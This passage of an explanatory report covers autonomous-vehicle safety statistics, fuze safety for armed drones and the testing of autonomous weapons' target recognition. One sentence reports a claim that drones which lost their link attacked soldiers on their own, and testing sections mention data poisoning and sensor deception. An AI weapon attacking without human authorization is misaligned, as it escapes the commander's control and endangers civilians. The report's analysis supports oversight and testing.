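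There are still too few deaths to judge whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. From the figures in Teoh and colleagues, about 2.2 human drivers are in a fatal crash per 100 million miles on comparable roads, which would mean about six in 271.3 million miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one fatal crash in the federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. If that were the only fatal crash in the whole record, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate, but a second crash would raise it to 2.3, which is above. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. It relies on serious injuries instead, which is sensible as long as fatal crashes resemble the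 ones that cause serious injuries.

### Old miles and new software

All these calculations assume that each mile carries the same risk, but Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that studies of automatic emergency braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers. This is a good reason to use the combined record to estimate how many crashes Waymo has prevented so far, but a weaker reason to use it to decide whether to trust a version released last week.

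Suppose a new version has driven 5 million miles with no deaths. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more informative. Human drivers would have about 19 over that distance, and a version as good as Waymo's average would have about 3. A count of 3 would rule out the new version being as dangerous as human drivers. But a version twice as dangerous as Waymo's average would still have 4 or fewer about one time in five, and nobody would notice the higher risk from that count.

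A company that changes its vehicle can justify counting some of the miles driven before the change if it shows that the change was small, such as a new map layer that doesn't affect how the car responds to pedestrians. If it replaces the sensors or retrains the main network, the earlier miles are mostly evidence that its engineers and procedures have produced a safe system before.

### Companies that publish less

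American operators must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by location, along with a list of crashes that outsiders can match to the federal reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no other company does this, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes of the kind a human driver would have reported to the police, which could be a good or bad record depending on how far its cars drove.

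Waymo's results can't substitute for missing results from other systems. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in the same city. Each company's data covered roughly a million miles or less.

In 2025, Tesla's quarterly reports gave one crash for every six to seven and a half million miles driven with its Autopilot driver-assistance software switched on, compared with one for about every 700,000 miles for the average American driver. A human supervises the software throughout and corrects its mistakes, so the Autopilot figure reflects the performance of the driver and software together. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. An outsider would need mileage by place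 and road type to correct for the highway driving, but the reports don't include it.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front seat. The company has to report the robotaxis' crashes, but in its early reports it withheld the descriptions as confidential. Researchers need those descriptions to apply the method that Teoh and colleagues used, and they can't calculate a crash rate without mileage.

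Driverless trucks have hardly any safety record yet. In early 2026 Aurora reported about 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions that it blamed on its own system. An average American vehicle would be in 0.8 police-reported crashes over that distance, and about 44 percent of such vehicles would be in none. Aurora's record would therefore be unsurprising even if its trucks were only average, and it is weaker evidence still because the count leaves out crashes Aurora blamed on others. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need almost 14 years to drive 275 million miles without a death.

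Delivery companies tend to announce how many parcels their drones have delivered or how far they have flown. Zipline, which began by carrying blood to Rwandan hospitals, has announced more than 100 million miles. At 60 mph, that distance takes about 1.7 million hours, not quite enough to confirm the target of one death per million flight hours, even if no one had died. Few other operators have flown nearly as far. They could more easily confirm an intermediate limit, such as one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, which takes only 3,000 hours without one. But companies rarely publish flight hours together with every loss of control, and estimating deaths from lost drones still requires an assumption about how often a falling drone kills someone.

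### Warning signs before a crash

Because crashes are rare, companies also count events that are expected to precede them. Common examples are hard braking, near misses and broken traffic rules. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a 2018 RAND framework by Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, calls these leading measures and calls outcomes such as injuries lagging measures.

Engineers usually define a near miss by time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 12 metres behind another and gaining on it at 8 metres per second is 1.5 seconds from a collision. Suppose a fleet comes within 1.5 seconds a thousand times a year, within 1 second a hundred times, and within half a second ten times. Each half-second closer to a collision cuts the number tenfold, so engineers might expect about one collision a year.

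Near misses can be used to estimate crash risk only if crashes are near misses that went slightly further. If a car hits a pedestrian because it never detected her, its log may contain no earlier near misses with people like her, since it didn't detect them either. Engineers need an independent way to find these near misses, such as having a more powerful program search the raw sensor data afterwards.

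Hard braking is more difficult to interpret. Human drivers often brake hard because they noticed something late. Software can also brake hard as a precaution, as in Waymo's simulated pedestrian scenarios. A fleet could therefore brake hard more often and injure fewer people, or brake gently because it failed to detect a hazard.

Counting broken rules is useful when the rule exists to prevent a particular kind of harm. Waymo issued a recall after its vehicles passed stopped school buses, which is dangerous even if no child is crossing at the time. Counting such violations can reveal the fault long before anyone is injured. Rolling slowly over a painted line at an empty junction probably predicts very little.

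Minor collisions are another possible indicator of injury risk. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reported that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. But in 41 percent of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo now reports, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A company could halve the number of these collisions by parking more carefully, without changing the risk at fast junctions. Before relying on any indicator, a company should check whether past changes in it were followed by changes in injuries, ideally across several cities or software versions.

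The number of disengagements is an especially poor indicator of safety. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control, and for years California published each company's annual count. Suppose one company tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while another tests in quiet suburbs and tells them to wait. The first might record a disengagement every 5,000 miles and the second every 20,000, even if the first has better software. Ranking companies by this number also rewards them for letting drivers intervene late, which is dangerous. The individual events are still worth studying, because engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

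### How to read a safety claim

On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced that the data were "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. This is a good claim to practise checking because the company publishes enough information to do so.

1. Find the number of events and the number of miles. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and the benchmark predicts about 1,023. The difference is roughly the 841 in the announcement.
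2. Check who was driving. These miles had no human driver, so nobody in the car was correcting the software.
3. Check that both sides count the same thing. Nationally, 3.3 vehicles per million miles are in police-reported crashes, but there are only 1.9 crashes, because most involve more than one vehicle. A company that confuses the two can be wrong by almost half. Waymo counts vehicles on both sides, but without its correction for unreported crashes the difference would be about 512 instead of 841, so "at least" is too strong.
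4. Note the roads, the dates and the software. The claim covers surface streets in five areas up to June 2026, and every version Waymo had used until then.
5. Work out how much could be chance. With no events, use 3/*n*. With a larger count *k*, go up and down by about 2√*k*, which gives 156 to 210 for Waymo's injury crashes.
6. Ask what would have happened otherwise. The 841 assumes that a human driver would have covered every one of those miles, including the ones the cars drove empty. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.
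7. Look for someone outside the company who has reached a similar answer. Teoh and colleagues found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, using different methods on an earlier part of the record.

Waymo could defend the narrower claim that, on surface streets in five American metropolitan areas, its cars have been in roughly 70 to 85 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver.

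## Keeping munitions safe aboard autonomous carriers

A drone that flies reliably can still kill its own crew if its munition explodes on the ground. The fuze, which controls when the main charge goes off, is meant to prevent this. Arming is the step that makes the munition able to detonate as designed. A safe fuze arms only after the munition has been launched and is far enough from the people who launched it.

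### From storage to return

The hazards change as a munition moves from its crate to the drone and into the air. For a reusable drone that carries one munition, they look like this:

| Stage | What can go wrong | What should protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A fall, heat or stray current sets off the charge | The fuze stays locked through anything that could happen in a crate or truck |
| Loading | Someone connects the munition while the drone is sending it power | The crew loads and powers the munition as late as possible |
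| Launch | The drone crashes beside its crew | The munition can't arm until it is far enough away |
| Transit | The drone turns back over friendly troops after arming | The munition arms as late as the mission allows |
| Release | The munition arms too close to the drone, or stays stuck to it | The fuze arms only after separation, and a sensor confirms that the munition has gone |
| Abort | The operator cancels the attack, but the munition stays armed | The fuze can return to a safe state, or the drone has a safe place to leave the munition |
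| Return | The crew approaches a munition that may be armed | Everyone treats it as armed until they have checked |
| Loss | A live munition lies where anyone could find it | The fuze disables itself, and disposal teams know how to make it safe |

The last two stages matter much more for drones than for artillery, because drones sometimes return with their munitions and shells don't. Suppose a unit flies 200 armed missions a month and 40 of the drones return with their munitions. If one returning munition in a thousand is armed while the operator's display shows it as safe, someone will walk up to an armed munition about once every two years.

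The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists an unsafe system returning to base and the loss of its weapons among its safety concerns. The guide has 36 precepts, or general rules, for managing, designing and operating these systems. Under two of them, crews should load and energize weapons as late as possible and consider the system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. Whether a state counts as safe depends on the stage, so an armed weapon is in a safe state when it is engaging a target but not when it is in storage.

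A lost munition can endanger people who had no part in launching it. In 2026 an American soldier died at Erbil Air Base in Iraq during a controlled detonation of a downed attack drone (CBS News, *U.S. soldier killed in Iraq during controlled explosion of Iranian drone*). Corcoran (2026), writing for the US Army War College, warns that drone swarms could leave "dudfields" of unexploded munitions. If 1,000 drones attacked and 5 percent of their charges failed to explode, disposal teams would have to find 50.

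### Two locks and a distance

Through the First World War, most fuzes relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent conditions for arming, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a talk published by the National Defense Industrial Association, an American industry body.

The main American standard is now MIL-STD-1316, and its NATO counterpart is STANAG 4187. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that the current American edition, 1316F, dates from August 2017 and that work on its successor has started. NATO issued its current version in June 2022. The two standards are based on the same principles.

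A fuze must have at least two independent locks, each able to prevent arming by itself. Each lock must release in response to a different physical condition, which the standards call an environment. As far as possible, these conditions should arise only in real use. An artillery shell, for example, accelerates violently and spins in the gun barrel. A truck may jolt the shell, but it won't also spin the shell the way the barrel does.

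Under Army guidelines published by NDIA, locks are independent only if one can fail or be defeated and the others still work. Velocity and acceleration don't count as separate conditions for releasing locks, because an object that accelerates from rest also gains speed, and one accident could release both locks.

The munition must also reach a safe separation distance before it arms, so that an explosion would no longer seriously endanger the crew or the launcher. If its fragments are dangerous out to 150 metres and it flies away at 30 metres per second, it needs at least five seconds. A timer would be enough for a munition that always flies straight, but not for a drone, which might still be hovering 20 metres from its crew after five seconds.

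The 1967 fire aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal shows why late connection and separation both matter. An electrical surge fired a rocket from a parked aircraft into another aircraft's fuel tank. Crews had been connecting the rockets' firing plugs early to save time and relying on a safety pin, which did not prevent the launch. The rocket's warhead did not explode because it had not armed, but the burning fuel set off bombs on the deck, and 134 people died.

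The standards also limit how often the locks may fail. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition, allows no more than one fuze in a million to arm or go off before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence. Engineers calculate failure rates from the fuze's manufacture until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. That period ends soon after firing for a shell, but for a drone that may come back, the calculation has to include landing and unloading, which are among the most dangerous moments.

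*MIL-STD-1316E* also requires an electrically fired fuze to lose its firing energy within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of its arming life, and to have features that help disposal teams make it safe. A fuze that is working as designed may therefore still have enough energy to fire when a soldier reaches a fallen munition after five minutes.

### When both locks fail together

If each lock fails once in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But like a drone's landing sensors, the locks can share a cause of failure, such as water in the casing. If *p* is the chance that a lock fails and *s* is the share of failures with such a cause, the chance that both fail is

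*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

If *p* is one in a thousand and *s* is 1 percent, the first term is 10 in a million and the second is about 0.98 in a million. Their sum is about one in 91,000, or 11 times the limit. The last column below applies each rate to 300,000 munitions, because the Pentagon has asked industry about making roughly that many drones, according to CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards*.

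| Share of failures with a common cause | Both locks fail | Expected among 300,000 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 30 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 150 |

Adding a third lock improves the joint failure rate only from one in 91,000 to one in 100,000 if 1 percent of failures affect all three locks. Making each of two locks ten times more reliable would lower the rate to about one in a million, but removing the common cause may be cheaper.

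Testing can't easily reveal the problem. By the rule of three, engineers would need to test 3 million fuzes without a failure to confirm a failure rate of one in a million directly. They could test each lock 3,000 times without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a thousand, but testing the locks separately doesn't show that they fail independently. The standard therefore requires verification by test and analysis "to the extent practical", and much of the safety case depends on engineers having searched properly for common causes of failure.

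### What autonomy changes

A gun crew has to load and fire a shell, so the shock of firing is good evidence that someone meant to launch it. On an autonomous carrier, software may send the signal that starts arming. The Department of Defense precepts allow a weapon to fire with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity", which can be software, under criteria that an operator has set or checked. The signal may then be evidence only that a program registered its criteria as met, perhaps an hour after the operator chose them.

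The precepts have become stricter. A presentation published by NDIA on the plan to rewrite them noted that the 2007 edition let autonomous systems take over any function and did not ensure that a human was involved at any level. Under the newer guide, autonomous systems should engage only targets that an authorized person has defined in advance, but software can still identify the wrong target. Fuze locks can't correct that mistake, because they protect against arming at the wrong time or place.

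An arming signal is also a poor substitute for a lock. NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, from a 2018 Army talk, describes a missile whose first arming condition combines a launch signal, a cable being unplugged and a message from the guidance computer that the missile has accelerated for several seconds. The quiz rejects this design and lists possible reasons, including that a launch signal is an event, not an environment, and that the fuze doesn't sense the acceleration itself. A faulty computer could send both the signal and the message while the missile was on a workbench.

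The danger is greater if both locks get their information from one computer, because they then give little more protection than a single lock. Suppose a drone's flight computer signals to one lock that the drone has taken off and to the other that it is 300 metres from its crew. If a technician replays a recorded flight to investigate a fault, the computer sends both signals while the drone is on the bench.

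The current American standard requires some electronic fuzes to split control between at least two separate logic devices, according to slides published by NDIA. This removes some shared causes of failure, such as a single damaged chip, but two devices that run the same program on the same data can still make the same mistake. Under the Army guidelines, the fuze should preferably have sensors separate from those that guide the weapon.

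Small drones also lack the launch conditions that older fuzes rely on. A quadcopter lifts off with about the same acceleration as when a person picks it up, and it doesn't spin like a shell. Its vibration may resemble that of a truck ride. Unlike a munition dropped from a drone, a loitering munition doesn't separate from anything after launch. Reusable drones also need a way to disarm the munition and let the crew verify that it is disarmed.

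Standards bodies are starting to address this. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new American guidelines, JOTP-057, for "safe and recoverable" remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones. NATO's counterpart, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026. JOTP-057 offers guidance for a particular kind of system, while MIL-STD-1316 contains the mandatory fuze requirements.

### Who reviews the design

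Three American services each have their own fuze safety authority. Barth (2026), in *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*, describes the Army's board as an independent group with seven voting members from different commands and 13 expert advisers. It reviews new fuzes, designs adapted from other forces, and changes that affect safety. Its remit includes uncrewed munition systems. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the Navy has a broader weapon-safety board with separate panels for fuzes and software.

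The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 91-205* requires the service's safety office to certify the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board's analyses before any new nonnuclear munition enters the inventory, regardless of its source. It also distinguishes the safety analysis from a legal review.

When two or more services plan to use a weapon, they follow the process in the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014). The developer compiles a safety data package, which the *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* calls the review boards' primary tool for evaluating a weapon. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, an article from the National Defense University, the joint review covers any weapon, whether crewed, semi-autonomous or autonomous. Developers use MIL-STD-882E to grade the remaining risks, and the precepts guide asks them to justify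 any departure from its precepts.

A July 2025 memo from Hegseth promised every squad low-cost, expendable drones and gave weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. The boards can still refuse a request, but they have less time to question an incomplete package. Users also want explosive payloads that they can attach to many carriers at the front line, according to Ostar-Exel and Picinic. Five carriers, six payloads and four software versions make 120 combinations. A board can review most of a payload's safety once if the payload senses its own arming conditions, but every combination may need a separate analysis if the payload relies on the carrier's computer.

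Small units are also taking on some of the work that factories once did. In August 2026, American soldiers and Marines in South Korea fitted C4 explosive to small drones and attacked targets on a range (Sampson, 2026, *US soldiers, Marines test explosive drones in South Korea*). It was the first time the division had used live ordnance with that drone. A board can approve a design and a procedure, but it can't inspect every weapon that a tired soldier assembles in the field. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon set clear minimum requirements for integrating systems. This could make a quick review more useful because developers would know in advance what to prove.

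### The Fort Polk explosion

A small pyrotechnic cartridge used to simulate combat in training exploded inside a building at Fort Polk, Louisiana, while a Special Forces soldier was trying to disconnect it from a drone during troubleshooting. He had a concussion and cuts to his arm and face, and soon returned to duty. An Army explosive safety specialist wrote a memo about the accident in March 2026, which CBS News obtained.

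The specialist suspected static electricity or radio energy, possibly combined with a poorly secured relay that let current pass through the drone's carbon-fibre frame, a path the design should have blocked. The Army had not given the cartridge a full material release, its formal finding that equipment is safe, works as required and can be supported in use.

The memo also claimed that the Pentagon was in such a rush that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". A Special Operations Command spokesperson confirmed that the memo was authentic but described the specialist's comments as opinion not based in fact. One minor accident can't prove a claim about the whole Pentagon, but engineers could test the suspected electrical path. The Army's central safety investigators were not asked to examine the accident. They investigate only when the cost of the damage is high enough or someone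 is killed or permanently injured, so they may never examine a near miss that could reveal a common fault.

### The Gaza explosion

On 24 September 2026 an Israeli explosive drone crashed inside an army post in northern Gaza. Two reservists, Nadav Kali and Ofek Moalem, approached it several minutes later, and it exploded and killed them after they picked it up. The Times of Israel's *Two reservists killed in IDF drone explosion accident during operations in Gaza* attributes this account to the military's preliminary inquiry. Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026) reports that the two had switched off the drone's remote control and were moving it away from other soldiers.

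Reports differ on how the drone came down, and the difference matters for the fuze. The Times of Israel reported that the drone crashed during takeoff. If so, investigators need to know why the charge could explode before the drone had reached a safe distance. JNS's *Two IDF reservists killed in Gaza drone explosion* reported that the drone had unexpectedly turned back towards its own troops. In that case the munition may have armed correctly, and the problem would be that nothing made it safe again. The military was considering a malfunction or enemy jamming as the cause, although it judged that Hamas lacked the equipment for jamming.

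Drones of this type had already failed to detonate at least seven times, and three had exploded while soldiers examined them in 2025, according to an Israeli television report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures*. The army's engineers had told soldiers not to approach or move fallen drones and to call a disposal team. But soldiers who follow that rule must leave a live charge in the middle of their own post, which gives them a strong reason to break it. A design that reliably makes the charge safe after a crash would protect them better than the rule does.

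After a fatal drone accident, the Israeli military grounded its explosive drones for 48 hours and its chief of staff ordered an expert inquiry under a brigadier general, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir orders establishment of expert team to examine fatal drone accident*. Israel National News' *IDF concerns* (2026) described the accident again on 9 October but gave no cause. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for such accidents because armies don't normally publish how many armed drones they fly, how many return with munitions aboard or how often a fuze arms too early.

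## Testing whether a weapon attacks the right target

A fuze can keep a munition from exploding beside its crew, but it doesn't affect what the munition hits. To estimate how often a weapon would attack the wrong target, testers place it among valid targets and other objects, in conditions close to those of battle, and count its mistakes. The loitering munition described earlier, for example, has orders to attack any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square. It has to find the tanks by itself and distinguish them from any tractors, burnt-out wrecks and ambulances there.

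### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Before its release in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

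Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. Together with training, this work should show that the weapon works as expected, that failures are unlikely and have limited effects, and that each attack stays within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator.

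A loitering munition can't receive instructions from its operator if the enemy is jamming its radio, so testers have to cut the link and check that it breaks off the attack. Some weapons apparently attack anyway. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones lost their link and then used onboard software to find and attack Russian soldiers. An American drone that could do this would count as an autonomous weapon, even if its operator normally chose every target.

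The directive's 2012 version said that these measures would "ensure" the results. The 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence" in them, although Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". The new wording is statistically sounder, because no number of trials can ensure that a mistake never happens. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient". It ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It also assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds, but doesn't set any.

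Changes to a weapon after its first operational test require more testing. Testers must check that new software has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where they can. A new operating state, such as a mode for searching without satellite positioning, may need its own tests. If a change lets the munition go from searching to attacking without a second check, the Pentagon's test director may order a new test of the whole weapon. The military must also watch for battlefield changes that make earlier test results unreliable. Three of ten officials in a recent audit of military AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

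### Senior review and its waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first review covers the design, test plans, risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal opinion. Before the second review, tests must assess the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

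The loitering munition would need both reviews. An air-defence battery that protects a staffed base from a sudden missile attack would be exempt if a crew supervises it and it attacks only equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. The directive doesn't define a substantial change, so a program office could treat a retrained network as either a routine update or a new algorithm.

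The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the testing was adequate.

The public record doesn't show how strict the reviews are or whether one has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a spokesperson said no weapon had needed a review. In August 2023 an official said the process had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

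### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so it could support a looser or a stricter directive.

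Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona feared a looser one. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, to make the host country restrict or expel American forces. Testers rarely consider an enemy with that aim. They usually assume that the enemy uses decoys to protect its own tanks, so a weapon that passes tests with decoy tanks might still fail when someone makes a bus look like a tank.

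The deadline was 3 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) still described the 2023 requirements as current on 16 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision since.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. The revised doctrine suggests that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both may be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future.

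### Legal review of new weapons

A weapon can pass its technical tests and still be illegal. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe a procedure, and states don't have to publish their findings.

A lawyer reviewing a rifle asks whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether any treaty bans it. The soldier aims the rifle, but software does some of the aiming for the loitering munition, so the lawyer also needs test results showing how often it attacks civilian vehicles and in which surroundings. A careful review might approve the munition for open desert and reject it for towns. If engineers later retrain the network, the lawyer has to decide whether the result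 is a new weapon, and Article 36 gives no rule for deciding this.

The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own rules have required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. In Britain, which ratified it, military lawyers review a weapon at several stages of its procurement. The Ministry of Defence has described the process publicly but does not publish the reviews. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, while the American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both phrases leave officials to decide what is appropriate for a given weapon, and in both countries they do so largely out of public view.

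### How the testing works

In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers try out parts of the weapon and correct the faults they find. The Department of Defense guidebook for this stage, dated September 2025, is advisory. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. "Attack enemy armour" is too broad because a tester can't say whether an abandoned tank counts. "Attack this tank when it is side-on in daylight" is testable, but covers few of the situations the munition will meet.

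The guidebook's recommended methods include testing on substitute platforms, trying to fool the system, and searching for the boundaries where its behaviour changes. For instance, engineers could fly the munition's camera and software on an ordinary drone and vary the height and angle until the software stops recognising a tank. The guidebook also points out that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. An operator can't correct a recogniser in the field the way a soldier can correct bad aim on the next shot.

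In operational testing, soldiers use the complete weapon in realistic conditions. The procedure for systems with AI appears in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual numbered 5000.101. It applies to weapons acquired by fast routes as well as slow ones. Much of it concerns who may see which data:

| Data set | What it is for | Who has it |
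|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the network's weights | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking progress and tuning settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measuring what the finished network can do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging how it would perform in operations | Testers only |

The independent set can't share any examples with the others. It should contain familiar scenes, unfamiliar ones and misleading inputs. If the developers could see it, they might adjust the network until it passed, and the score would no longer predict how the network performs on new tanks in new places.

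Once the network scores well on pictures, testers install it on the munition's own computer, because engineers may have compressed it to fit a smaller chip, and compression can change its outputs. They also test whether operators can predict what the weapon will do and notice when it does something else. Specialists attack the system, for example by slipping misleading data into its training set or altering its camera's input. The test organisations must also support ways to detect when battlefield data no longer resemble the test data, and to return the weapon to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

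The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, or to reinforcement learning. It is meant to cover them once test procedures have matured. Until then, a program that plans to let either choose targets has no established operational-test procedure to follow.

### A good recogniser with mostly false alarms

The manual requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the recogniser's classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of the objects it reports as targets that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. The same weapon can score very differently on these measures.

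Suppose the square contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are valid targets. The recogniser finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 valid targets | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 990 other objects | 19.8 | 970.2 |

The accuracy is 98 percent and the recall is 95 percent, but the precision is only 9.5 / 29.3, or 32 percent. If the munition attacked everything its recogniser flagged, about two out of three attacks would hit the wrong object. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide, because a recogniser that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

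A developer could test a tank recogniser on 500 tanks and 500 other objects. If it found 475 of the tanks and raised 10 false alarms, its precision would be 98 percent. That precision would not hold on a battlefield, where valid targets are much rarer. With about 100 other objects for every tank, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one object in 2,000 to reach 95 percent precision, compared with one in 50 in the test. Engineers could make it flag only the clearest cases, but then it would miss more tanks.

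Asking an operator to confirm each target helps less than it might seem. If the operator rejects nine out of ten false alarms and no real targets, about one attack in six still hits the wrong object. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that people who approve a system's target recommendations often lack the time or information to challenge them, Military Times reported.

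An average can also hide the worst mistakes. If five of the 990 other objects are ambulances and the recogniser flags 40 percent of ambulances, they add only two false alarms to a total of about 20. Testers need separate results for ambulances, buses, friendly vehicles and anything else the weapon must never attack. They should also record which objects caused the false alarms, because a strike that kills a bus's passengers is far worse than one that wastes a munition on a burnt-out tank.

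### How many trials it takes

Suppose the Pentagon decided that the munition may make at most one unintended engagement in 1,000 attacks. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 trials without such a mistake to have 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below that limit. One mistake would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,740. At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. Most trials can use an unarmed munition that breaks off just before impact, so most of the cost is for flying time, crews and range space.

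The trials must also be independent. If testers fly the munition 100 times at each of 30 sites, the runs at one site share the same terrain, vehicles and light, so their results are likely to be similar. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number at each site, and ρ measures how alike the results at one site are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275 independent ones. A clean record would then show only that the rate is probably below one in 90. Flying ten times at each of 300 sites would be worth about 1,580 independent trials for the same number of flights.

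A trial can show whether a weapon attacks the wrong targets only if it includes objects the weapon might mistake for targets. Three thousand attacks on lone tanks in an empty desert would not show whether the weapon also attacks ambulances. Testers also have to decide whether to count errors per object or per flight. If the recogniser wrongly flags one object in 1,000, a contractor could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1 percent, but if it examines 100 objects on each flight, it will wrongly flag at least one on nearly 10 percent of flights.

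Testers need many more trials if the commander wants the same assurance in all conditions. Three kinds of weather, by day and night, in open country and in towns, make 12 combinations, which would take 36,000 trials. No program is likely to fly that many, so testers run most of them using simulation and stored images, and use real flights to check the simulation. Alternatively, they can approve the weapon only for the combinations they have tested thoroughly.

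### Why the results may not last

The enemy will try to defeat the weapon once it appears on the battlefield. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes a relevant trial in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot's sensors to detect people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. More days of training on ordinary walking would have improved its test score without fixing this weakness.

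The recogniser's results can also get worse without anyone trying to fool it. Snow may cover the tanks, or the unit may move to a region with different tractors. Even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay as the testers measured them, precision will fall when there are fewer tanks to find. If the enemy withdraws eight of the ten tanks, the recogniser will still produce about 20 false alarms but only about 1.9 hits, so its precision will fall from 32 percent to under 9 percent.

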